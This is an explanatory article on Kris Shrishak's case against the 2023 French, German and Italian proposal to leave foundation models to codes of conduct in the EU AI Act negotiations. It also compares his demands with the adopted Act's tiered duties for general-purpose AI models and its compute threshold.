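# Kris Shrishak on binding rules for foundation models in the 2023 EU AI Act negotiations

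## The dispute over foundation models in the 2023 negotiations

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, reached a deal on it in December 2023. A few weeks before that deal, France, Germany and Italy tried to take foundation models out of the binding text. Developers train these models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The three governments wanted codes of conduct for the models instead, with no sanctions at first.

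Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), publicly opposed the plan in two opinion articles for the broadcaster Euronews during the standoff. *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* (2023) appeared on 15 November and *Regression to self-regulation* (2023) a week later. In the second, Shrishak argued that self-regulation would leave the AI industry unaccountable.

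### A law built on intended purpose

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended use. *Byte by byte* (2023), published by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, says the proposal would have banned some applications, put stricter rules on a "high-risk" group and left most AI with few duties or none. The high-risk group covered areas such as employment, education, policing and migration. A system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, determined whether it belonged to the group. For example, if a company sold software for ranking job applicants, that stated use would determine which rules applied.

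A language model has no single intended purpose. The same model can draft a birthday greeting, screen CVs or answer a patient's questions, and its developer may not know which of these a customer has in mind. If systems are classified by purpose, the model belongs to no category until somebody builds a product with it, and the duties then fall on that builder. Shrishak called this a "gaping hole" in the proposal, and added that evidence of harm from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, was already accumulating in 2021. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, give the more forgiving explanation that the general public had barely heard of such models when the Commission wrote its draft.

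Much of the later dispute was about the difference between a model and a system. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system, the product that people use, with a model inside it. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under the three governments' plan, the Act would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4. Shrishak writes of "AI systems like GPT" where the negotiators would have said foundation models.

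The Council had tried to fill the gap well before November 2023. Its presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and Kohn and van Neerven trace the drafts from one presidency to the next. The Slovenian presidency added an article that excluded general-purpose AI from the Act unless somebody sold or used it for a regulated application. The French presidency then imposed certain obligations on general-purpose AI that might be put to high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet the full high-risk requirements. The first Council draft to impose duties on general-purpose AI therefore came from a French presidency, but that is weak evidence of what the French government wanted, because a presidency brokers between governments.

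### From Parliament's rules to the walkout

Parliament was still working out its position when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the two members leading the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament dropped that idea and in June adopted a new Article 28b, which set separate duties for foundation models whatever their eventual use. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, providers would have had to account to the authorities for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have had to disclose that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

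Parliament, Council and Commission then began the trilogue, their closed negotiation, and Spain chaired the Council from July. On 17 October the Spanish presidency circulated possible compromises, which Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported under a headline about a "tiered approach" to foundation models. After a trilogue session on 24 October, a deal on tiered rules looked likely, and Parliament gave up its plan for uniform ones.

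Under the Spanish presidency's text of 5 November, as summarised by Kohn and van Neerven, every provider of a foundation model would have to document its performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Two days later, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models in the Draft* (2023), the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce some of these duties, with power to demand access to a model. The Council and Parliament still disagreed over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act.

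On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. The next day Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the chance of the Act passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday his estimate was back to even odds.

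### The joint paper

Italy, France and Germany circulated a written alternative on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Reuters and Euractiv had reported it by the next day. The document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), is a "non-paper", an informal text that governments use to float a position. Its key phrase is "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

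The mandatory part was small, requiring developers only to write a model card for each foundation model and make it available. The card would give the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments listed as examples the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), the intended use, known limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They would have based the content of the cards on "best practices within the developers community", which would have given the industry a large say in the standard it had to meet. For the codes, they pointed to principles that the G7 countries were defining in their Hiroshima process and to the draft Act's existing article on voluntary codes.

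"An AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the model cards. Press reports described this body as a European authority, but the governments did not specify that it would be European. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer's infringements to the body, which should then make suspected violations public, the only consequence developers would face at first.

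Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, whose length the governments did not specify. Somebody would then have had to repeatedly observe and report breaches that developers left uncorrected, and an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment would have followed. The authorities "could" then set up a sanction system, but they did not have to, and its penalties would not have covered the breaches that prompted it. The governments wanted the codes to secure models against abuse as well as to provide transparency, yet only breaches of the transparency requirements counted towards sanctions. On a literal reading, a developer with a complete model card and a badly secured model would never have triggered the process.

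It is less clear whether a developer could have stayed out. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, described voluntary commitments that would bind the providers that signed up to them. The joint paper did not mention signing up and called the self-regulation mandatory.

### The governments' reasons

The three governments mainly argued that rules should target the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". On this view, a rule for general-purpose systems made sense because a system will be put to some use. A rule for models would burden a technology before anyone had used it, and so break with the 2021 design. The governments described such rules as "un-tested norms" and noted that the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, already applied.

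Their other reason was competition. They wanted a framework in which "European players can emerge". Volker Wissing, then Germany's minister for digital affairs, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, was more guarded and spoke of balancing opportunities against risks in an area not yet defined technically or legally.

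The competition argument does not fit well with the governments' rejection of tiers because, as Kohn and van Neerven point out, the upper tier would have applied mostly to non-European companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that this tier would have covered about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. A government that only wanted to protect its own start-ups might have welcomed such a rule. One explanation, reported by Reuters, is that the three governments feared lighter duties for smaller European providers would reduce trust in those providers and drive customers away. But the lower tier would also have applied to all providers, including start-ups, which have fewer people to do the paperwork.

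On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, estimated the cost to developers of a similar list of disclosures. Its researchers rated most items as costing next to nothing, since developers already hold the information. A few, such as describing the data sources and the steps taken against risks, carried "some cost". The estimate was informal, left out legal costs, and came from people who wanted a two-tier law. But it was itemised, and the researchers challenged developers who complained about the burden to name the especially onerous items.

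### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Contemporary accounts of the governments' change of position often mention two AI companies: Mistral AI, a French start-up only months old, and Aleph Alpha, a German company that had just raised about $500 million. The IAPP reported that France and Germany argued that the Act would harm firms like Mistral, and Kohn and van Neerven wrote that the governments acted under pressure from national AI companies.

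Most of the detail comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which drew on two other lobbying watchdogs, LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. These groups are campaigners arguing a position, so their counts of meetings are more reliable than their account of motives. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August, its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at a cabinet retreat. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI models and never the models themselves.

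Mistral, with 22 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it was founded. Representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, also dined together with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, marvelled afterwards on Twitter that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce a measure based on it the next.

Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023 and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2026), the record of a hearing before a French parliamentary inquiry. In 2023 he helped launch an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the draft Act and warned that the law could kill Mistral, as ITPro's *France,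 Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported.

Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts this with O's remark as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation". Responding under oath to a similar suggestion in 2026, O said his positions had not changed at all. The two positions can be reconciled. O told the inquiry that he favoured strict rules for risky uses, such as AI products for children, and objected only to regulating the technology itself. He also complained of money spent on lawyers, a cost that the Stanford estimate omits.

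Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the same case two days before the joint paper circulated, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2023). Mensch argued that people can write malware in the programming language C, yet nobody regulates C for that reason, and that a language model likewise has no particular use of its own.

The argument clearly resembles the governments' reasoning, but this is limited evidence of influence because the idea was in circulation before Mistral existed. Microsoft had urged the Commission in March 2023 to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, and OpenAI had argued the same just before it released ChatGPT. The two start-ups' access to ministers is well documented, but it is an inference that this access changed the governments'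 minds. The inference is reasonable for France, given Polu's tweet.

The start-ups and the American companies were not cleanly on opposite sides either. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, and Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral had been negotiating the deal while it lobbied. European business was also split. According to Stanford CRFM, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models.

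### The end of the deadlock

Parliament rejected the joint paper. One of its officials told Euractiv (2023), "This is a declaration of war". Voss responded that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was asking for exactly those.

On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term the final Act uses. Kohn and van Neerven report that the proposal kept two tiers, with computing power as the first measure of systemic risk. It required model cards from every provider and added non-binding codes of practice, but it did not mention sanctions.

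Negotiators met again on 27 November but made no progress. Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament would now accept a code of conduct if it came with some basic obligations and if binding rules applied to models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. France, Germany and Italy still did not support its compromise just before the member states' ambassadors discussed the question on 1 December.

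The last trilogue opened on the afternoon of 6 December. Negotiators settled the foundation-model question in the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and completed the deal shortly before midnight on 8 December. It set binding rules for the models and kept the codes as an aid to complying with them. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the three governments had largely won, because most of the obligations Parliament had proposed in June were gone.

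The two start-ups found the final Act acceptable. Mensch told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis called it "fine", crediting "significant improvements on the finish line". Bertuzzi (2025) reported that, in March 2025, Mensch still considered the law premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and no longer Europe's biggest problem.

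## Shrishak's case against self-regulation

Shrishak published his response to the joint paper on 22 November 2023, four days after the three governments circulated it. He called the proposal "disappointing, but not surprising", because lawmakers had already let AI companies judge themselves in several smaller ways. He and Johnny Ryan, a senior fellow at ICCL, had set out much of his reasoning in letters to Parliament and the Commission in 2021 and 2022.

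His case against the joint paper comes from this one article. His Euronews piece came out before the governments circulated their text, and later press coverage was mostly about the final deal. The European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* lists eleven outlets that carried ICCL's comments on the deal, including CNN and the *New York Times*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act's post-agreement commentary* announced a podcast on the same subject with Shrishak and the law professor Philipp Hacker.

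### A draft that already relied on self-assessment

Shrishak's article begins with the technology industry's record. He wrote that online advertisers had neglected data protection, and that evidence from them and from Facebook whistleblowers showed that self-regulation had "contributed to significant harms", but he gave no details. The advertising example comes from ICCL's 2022 letter to the Commission, *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act*. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to assess the risks of certain kinds of data processing themselves. ICCL wrote that the advertising industry had widely neglected these assessments, and cited a Belgian ruling that the industry's consent pop-ups were unlawful.

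The example fits the joint paper imperfectly, since the GDPR is binding and carries heavy fines. It shows that companies may neglect a duty to assess themselves even when they could be fined. That counts against a scheme with no fines, but it also suggests that a binding rule achieves little if nobody checks compliance. Open Future, a group that works on open access to knowledge and technology, draws a closer parallel with social networks in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). Those networks grew for years before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act.

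Shrishak added that the AI Act itself had relied on self-assessment since 2021. The Commission's draft allowed most providers of high-risk systems to check their own compliance. The Commission reasoned that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and it counted on "strong ex-post enforcement", meaning that authorities would catch problems once products were on the market.

ICCL doubted that national authorities would reliably check AI systems after release, because the systems are opaque and the authorities would struggle to recruit people who could investigate them. The Commission had estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 full-time staff, which ICCL considered far too few. Providers from outside the EU could also look for a country with a lax or poorly funded authority. If ICCL was right, the draft had removed the outside check before release without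 providing a reliable replacement.

The letter also identified a gap in the duty to report serious incidents. A provider had to report an incident only after establishing a definite or reasonably likely causal link to its system. Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank emergency patients and somebody dies after a long wait. The provider could blame understaffing or a faulty data feed, and would then not have to report the death. ICCL wanted providers to report whenever an AI system was part of the system that failed, and to include minor malfunctions and near-misses.

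ICCL also wanted every provider of an AI system to register in the public database, including those that did not consider their systems high-risk. It wanted individuals and the groups representing them to be able to take companies to court and to lodge complaints that authorities would have to act on within set times. Inspectors, it argued, should be able to examine systems remotely and without notice. EU product law already let market authorities make unannounced visits and reverse-engineer products, and ICCL objected that the draft AI Act did not carry these powers over.

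By November 2023, Shrishak thought that Parliament and the Council had made matters worse by allowing companies "to choose whether their AI systems are high-risk or not". However, Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the chance for developers to "demonstrate that a system does not pose a high risk". The CCIA noted that the Commission's original draft had not allowed this.

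A developer would have to meet a test, so "choose" is too strong a word, but the developer would judge for itself whether it had met the test. Two other organisations objected on the same ground, according to the European AI & Society Fund. AlgorithmWatch called the developers' say in classification a major loophole, and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe wanted companies to prove that a system was not high-risk by submitting an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights.

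### Models without an intended purpose

Shrishak's complaint that the draft ignored models such as GPT-3 goes back to October 2021, thirteen months before ChatGPT's release. In ICCL's *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?* (2021), he and Ryan wrote to Brando Benifei about the draft's definition of an AI system as software that pursues "a given set of human-defined objectives". They argued that this wording left out AI with "indeterminate uses", such as GPT-3.

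They proposed that an external body assess such AI for all foreseeable uses and misuses before deployment. Otherwise, they warned, a provider could pick the lowest risk category by default. They also wanted the foreseeable uses listed in the Act's public database, so that outsiders could see what a provider had expected. The letter also dealt with systems that are harmless alone but risky in combination, a problem Shrishak left out of the 2023 article.

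The letter weakens the excuse that hardly anyone had heard of these models when the Commission wrote its draft. Specialists had already studied them, though the public may not have known of them. ICCL cited three studies: OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3, which discussed bias by gender and race; a Middlebury Institute report on the model's potential to radicalise people; and work showing that an earlier model could reveal personal data from its training material. The first two appeared in 2020, before the Commission's proposal.

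These studies mostly recorded what the models produced when researchers prompted them. They are good evidence of a foreseeable risk but weaker evidence for Shrishak's later statement that "evidence of harms" was accumulating in 2021. But the law was meant to prevent harm, so a foreseeable risk was reason enough to ask whether the definition covered the models.

### Why follow a rule without sanctions?

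In the article, Shrishak made a new argument about incentives. He asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and why any company would follow it. He expected that "rule breakers will have a free ride" while companies that followed the rules bore the cost.

Shrishak predicted that self-regulation would let harmful and poorly tested systems into the EU and leave competition only between rule-breakers. For example, a code might ask two companies with similar models to spend three months on safety tests before each release. If one skips the tests, it can release sooner and charge less. Unless that company is penalized, its competitor loses customers for being careful and has a reason to skip the tests next time. Both might prefer a market in which everybody tests, but neither can bring that about alone.

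The free-rider argument works only if compliance is expensive and customers do not reward it. It is therefore weak for the model card, the one mandatory item in the joint paper. The card was probably cheap, since Stanford CRFM rated most disclosures of this kind as costing next to nothing, so a company would gain little by refusing to write one. The argument is strong for the rest of the codes, because testing a model thoroughly and securing it against abuse cost much more, and breaches of the security requirements would never have counted towards sanctions under the joint paper.

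Customers could in principle make up for missing sanctions, for example if a bank paid extra for a well-tested model, but they would need evidence they could trust. The joint paper would have made suspected violations public. However, *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that developers write model cards from their own assessments, which no third party verifies.

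Open Future also thought that companies would avoid the cost of transparency unless the law required it, and called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. Its evidence was a research paper, co-written by a former OpenAI board member, that classed investment in more interpretable models and incentives for sharing information as "reducible costs". The phrase describes a type of cost, so it is weak evidence of what companies do when nobody is checking.

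Shrishak added that the proposal might encourage "innovation" in getting around rules, as in the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Like the advertisers, Volkswagen was evading binding law. The scandal is therefore weak evidence that voluntary rules fail, but it is a good argument for the unannounced inspections that ICCL had requested in 2022, because a company cannot prepare for a test it does not expect. Under the joint paper, a developer would hardly have needed such a trick, because it would have reported its own test results.

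The Future of Life Institute gives a better example of a voluntary code failing. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. It is unclear whether a developer could have left the governments' scheme the same way.

Shrishak did support voluntary reporting of AI near-misses, events that almost became serious incidents. Six months earlier, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, Shrishak (2023) had recommended a scheme modelled on aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system. He wrote that most public knowledge of AI incidents came from media reports, and that cataloguing these did not prevent new incidents. He wanted developers and users of AI to have incentives to share near-misses.

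This seems to contradict the question of why any company would follow a rule without sanctions. It also differs from the 2022 letter, in which ICCL wanted the Act's mandatory reports to include near-misses. The positions are compatible if the two kinds of scheme serve different purposes. People are more likely to admit a mistake that caused no harm if they will not be punished for it, and airlines use this kind of reporting alongside binding safety rules. The three governments wanted codes instead of binding rules on models. This reconciliation is an inference, as Shrishak did not discuss aviation in the November article.

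### Three corrections to the article

Shrishak described the codes as having no "sanction for violations". Italy, France and Germany had written that no sanctions would apply "initially", and they allowed for a body that could check the model cards. His article therefore overstates the point, but the incentive it describes remains. Since only repeated, uncorrected breaches could lead to sanctions, a company could ignore the code until somebody complained, then comply, and be no worse off than if it had complied from the start.

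The governments might have answered that the prospect of a later sanction system would make companies behave responsibly. But such a system would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so each company could rely on the others to prevent its introduction. This is the free-rider problem again, though milder, because only about ten companies were likely to fall in the proposed upper tier. In so small a group, each would know that its own conduct might bring on the stricter law.

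The article also says that the governments wanted companies to self-regulate "AI systems like GPT". The exemption covered only models, so OpenAI would still have had legal duties for ChatGPT. Shrishak's conclusion that the AI industry would "remain unaccountable" is therefore too broad. It holds much better for the models themselves, because a company that supplied only models would have had no binding duty under the Act beyond the model card. The governments also did not specify what the rules for general-purpose systems would require, so nobody could tell how much accountability those rules would have added.

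Finally, Shrishak wrote that companies could decide whether to be regulated at all, because the Act "only regulates high-risk AI systems". The draft also banned some uses and, according to the online magazine Coda Story, set transparency duties for a separate limited-risk level that included systems such as chatbots. A company that classified its system as not high-risk would still have been subject to the bans and those duties.

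Most of the law, however, would not have applied to it. The European Commission later told Parliament that the Act's requirements fall "for the most part" on a small number of high-risk systems, and that many of these need only self-assessment to comply. The Commission presented this as good news for businesses worried about paperwork. Shrishak described the Act in similar terms but saw this as a weakness.

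### The industry's case for regulating uses

The day after the article appeared, 33 European industry associations published a joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), addressed to the negotiators rather than to Shrishak. They wanted the Act to focus on "high-risk uses, not specific technologies", and supported the member states seeking to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They wrote that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% by 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI start-ups valued at over a billion dollars came from the EU.

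Their most concrete figure was for compliance costs, which they said could be well over €300,000 for a company of 50 employees putting a single AI-enabled product on the market. But that figure came from a study for the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no separate rules for foundation models. It measures the burden of regulating products, the approach DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep, so freeing model developers from duties would not have reduced it.

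Six technology associations, among them the CCIA and DOT Europe, issued a similar statement on 27 November. They objected that calling a model "highly capable" does little to show how risky the products built with it are, which is a fair criticism of the proposed tiers. They also asked for the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for model providers to pass information on capabilities and limitations to the companies using their models. So even these opponents of model rules accepted that a company needs information from the developer to judge its product, and they wanted the law to address this.

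Shrishak's question about incentives is also separate from the question of whether to regulate uses or technology. If all the risk lay in uses, models would not need codes of conduct either. But Italy, France and Germany wanted codes partly to secure foundation models "against abuse", which implies that a developer's choices matter before anyone builds a product. The three governments therefore needed a reason to expect developers to follow the codes, and the industry statements did not provide one.

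CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank outside the industry, raised a different objection in a commentary published two days after Shrishak's article. It argued that lawmakers could have extended the draft's voluntary codes to general-purpose AI and adapted the policy once the Act was in force. Instead, they had added new provisions during the trilogue, when, in its view, evidence-based policymaking with public participation becomes impossible. The Commission's impact assessment had not considered any of these provisions.

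This is a stronger case for codes than the one about start-ups because it does not depend on companies behaving well forever. It would justify waiting for evidence if somebody collected that evidence and acted on it. But the three governments did not say how long their observation period would last, and nobody was obliged to act when it ended. Lawmakers were also partly responsible for the lack of preparation, since ICCL had raised the problem with Parliament two years earlier.

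### The burden on companies that build on models

Other critics argued that if model developers have no duties, the work of complying falls on their customers. Shrishak's article does not make this argument. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance responded to the joint paper with *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. DW, the German broadcaster, reported the alliance's warning that the costs could overburden small and medium-sized companies, create legal uncertainty and slow the adoption of AI.

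A small company might build a tool for screening job applicants on top of another company's model. Because hiring is a high-risk use, the small company is responsible for the tool. If the model rates women's applications lower because of patterns in its training data, the company can test for the bias and try to filter it out, but it cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. The Mozilla Foundation argued more generally that smaller companies would have to fix flaws built into the models, and sometimes could not. The Future of Life Institute added that a flaw in a model spreads to every product that uses the model, so it makes sense to deal with the flaw at the source.

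A model card would have helped a little, since a company that knows about a bias can avoid the model or warn its users, but the company may still be unable to fix the bias. A large customer might negotiate for repairs or compensation, while a start-up with ten employees has little bargaining power. The Future of Life Institute expected that many companies would be unable to avoid the big developers' models, much as they cannot avoid the large online platforms.

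This argument addressed the three governments' own concern about competitiveness. Shrishak wrote mainly about fundamental rights, which a minister could weigh against growth and jobs, but the alliance, which claimed to speak for more than 45,000 enterprises, said the governments' plan would harm European business. The alliance's argument also gives a reason, missing from Shrishak's article, for regulating models even where the law already covers the systems built on them.

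The alliance's remedy was close to ICCL's. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* reports that the alliance wanted third parties to assess whether providers of large foundation models were following the rules. Shrishak and Ryan had asked for an external assessment of such AI in 2021. The lack of one was among Shrishak's complaints about the December deal, according to the European AI & Society Fund's summary of comments Shrishak made to the Spanish news site elDiario.

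## What the adopted rules require, compared with what Shrishak asked for

The EU adopted the AI Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the final text's name for foundation models. Article 3 defines a GPAI model as one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. The definition does not depend on the model's intended purpose, so the duties apply even if nobody has built a product with it. Shrishak had wanted binding duties and coverage of models without a fixed purpose, and the Act provides both.

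Fox (2023), in *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, welcomed the change from "a mere voluntary commitment" to binding rules as the right step, though one with gaps. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) point out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the duties also bind American companies that want to operate in the EU. The duties therefore cover OpenAI and Google as well as Mistral.

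### What every provider has to do

Article 53 sets out the lower tier of rules, four duties for providers of all GPAI models. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it designed, trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

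Much of this resembles the model card in the joint paper, except that the law now prescribes the contents. The three governments' plan may have been more open in one respect, because they wanted developers to make the card available, apparently to anyone, whereas Article 53 requires providers to publish only the training summary.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and architecture, do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or other companies. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The law firm Philip Lee's guide, *Artificial Intelligence Act finally there*, notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The reasoning is presumably that anyone can study an open model, but its parameters do not show how the developer tested it.

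In the first of his two Euronews articles, Shrishak argued that small companies could not build on GPAI unless its developers "assess, document, and fix" the risks. He gave the example of a healthcare provider whose chatbot gives patients false information. The provider might have to repair the chatbot without access to the datasets and information needed.

Under Article 53, that company would get a description of the training data and of the model's known limits, but not the data itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a reform of July 2026, strengthened a separate rule for high-risk systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), when a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not do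 this. A large developer could put such a clause in its standard terms, which would leave the small company with the problem Shrishak described.

### How a model enters the upper tier

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

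Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

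Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so Article 51 uses training computation as a first measure. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This total includes any fine-tuning before release.

A common approximation gives the number of operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Take two models trained on 15 trillion tokens:

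- With 400 billion parameters, the training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the line.
- With 70 billion parameters, it takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below it.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Training runs of this size take planning, so the provider will often know before the model exists. The provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the upper tier unless the provider persuades the Commission.

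The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, performance on benchmarks, autonomy and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, if it has new reasons.

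The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes this necessary. The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which was still on the Commission's website in late November, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55.

### Whether the line is in the right place

The argument for two tiers is that testing for large-scale risks is expensive and most models do not need it. Daniel Privitera, the head of the Berlin think tank KIRA, argued in a Table.Media interview during the standoff that lawmakers should limit strict rules to the strongest models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies developed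 models with systemic risk. On those figures, a small start-up was unlikely to enter the upper tier by accident.

However, the threshold leaves out the models Shrishak complained about. His example of irresponsible development was a text generator that Mistral released in September 2023 without a moderation mechanism. He wrote that within days, somebody had shown that anyone could use it to produce detailed instructions on ethnic cleansing.

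That model, Mistral 7B, has about seven billion parameters. By the same formula, Mistral would have had to train it on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 16 times as many as in the examples above. Mistral also released it under an open-source licence. Unless the Commission designated it, the provider of a similar model released today would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and neither would stop the model from writing such instructions.

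GPT-3, which ICCL had discussed in its 2021 letter, would also fall in the lower tier. OpenAI trained the model's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The Commission could cite the number of users to support designating such a model, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

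Whether this is a serious gap depends on the harm. A weak model is unlikely to give useful help with a cyberattack that needs expert skill, so it makes sense to concentrate on the most capable models for that danger. Training computation is a much poorer guide to bias or abusive text, because small models produce these too. Under the legal definition, a provider can also argue that a bias shared by small and large models is not "specific to" high-impact capabilities and so is not a systemic risk. Many harms to fundamental rights, Shrishak's main concern, are of this kind.

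The category is also uncertain because it combines a fixed computation threshold with a standard that changes as models improve. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may fall far behind while its training computation stays the same. Conversely, better training methods can let a new model match an older one with fewer operations. Benchmarks could correct for both problems, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, raised doubts about the benchmarking methods.

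Shrishak did not propose a compute threshold or a systemic-risk tier in either Euronews article. He named OpenAI, Google and Mistral as developers that should assess and fix risks. This suggests he wanted substantial duties for smaller developers too, but it does not show what he thought of a threshold.

### The other demands

Most of the remaining demands come from the ICCL letters of 2021 and 2022, which concerned AI systems in general. The law treats systems and models differently, so it can meet a demand for one but not the other.

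| Demand | Result | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for model developers | Met | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Coverage of models without a fixed purpose | Met | Articles 3(63) and 53 |
| Developers assess and fix risks | Partly met: upper tier only | Article 55(1) |
| Outside assessment before deployment | Not met for models; limited for systems | Articles 43 and 55(1) |
| Public registration of uses | Partly met | Articles 49, 52(6) and 71 |
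| Wider incident reporting | Partly met | Articles 26(5), 55(1) and 73 |
| Near-miss reporting | Not met | Article 3(49) |
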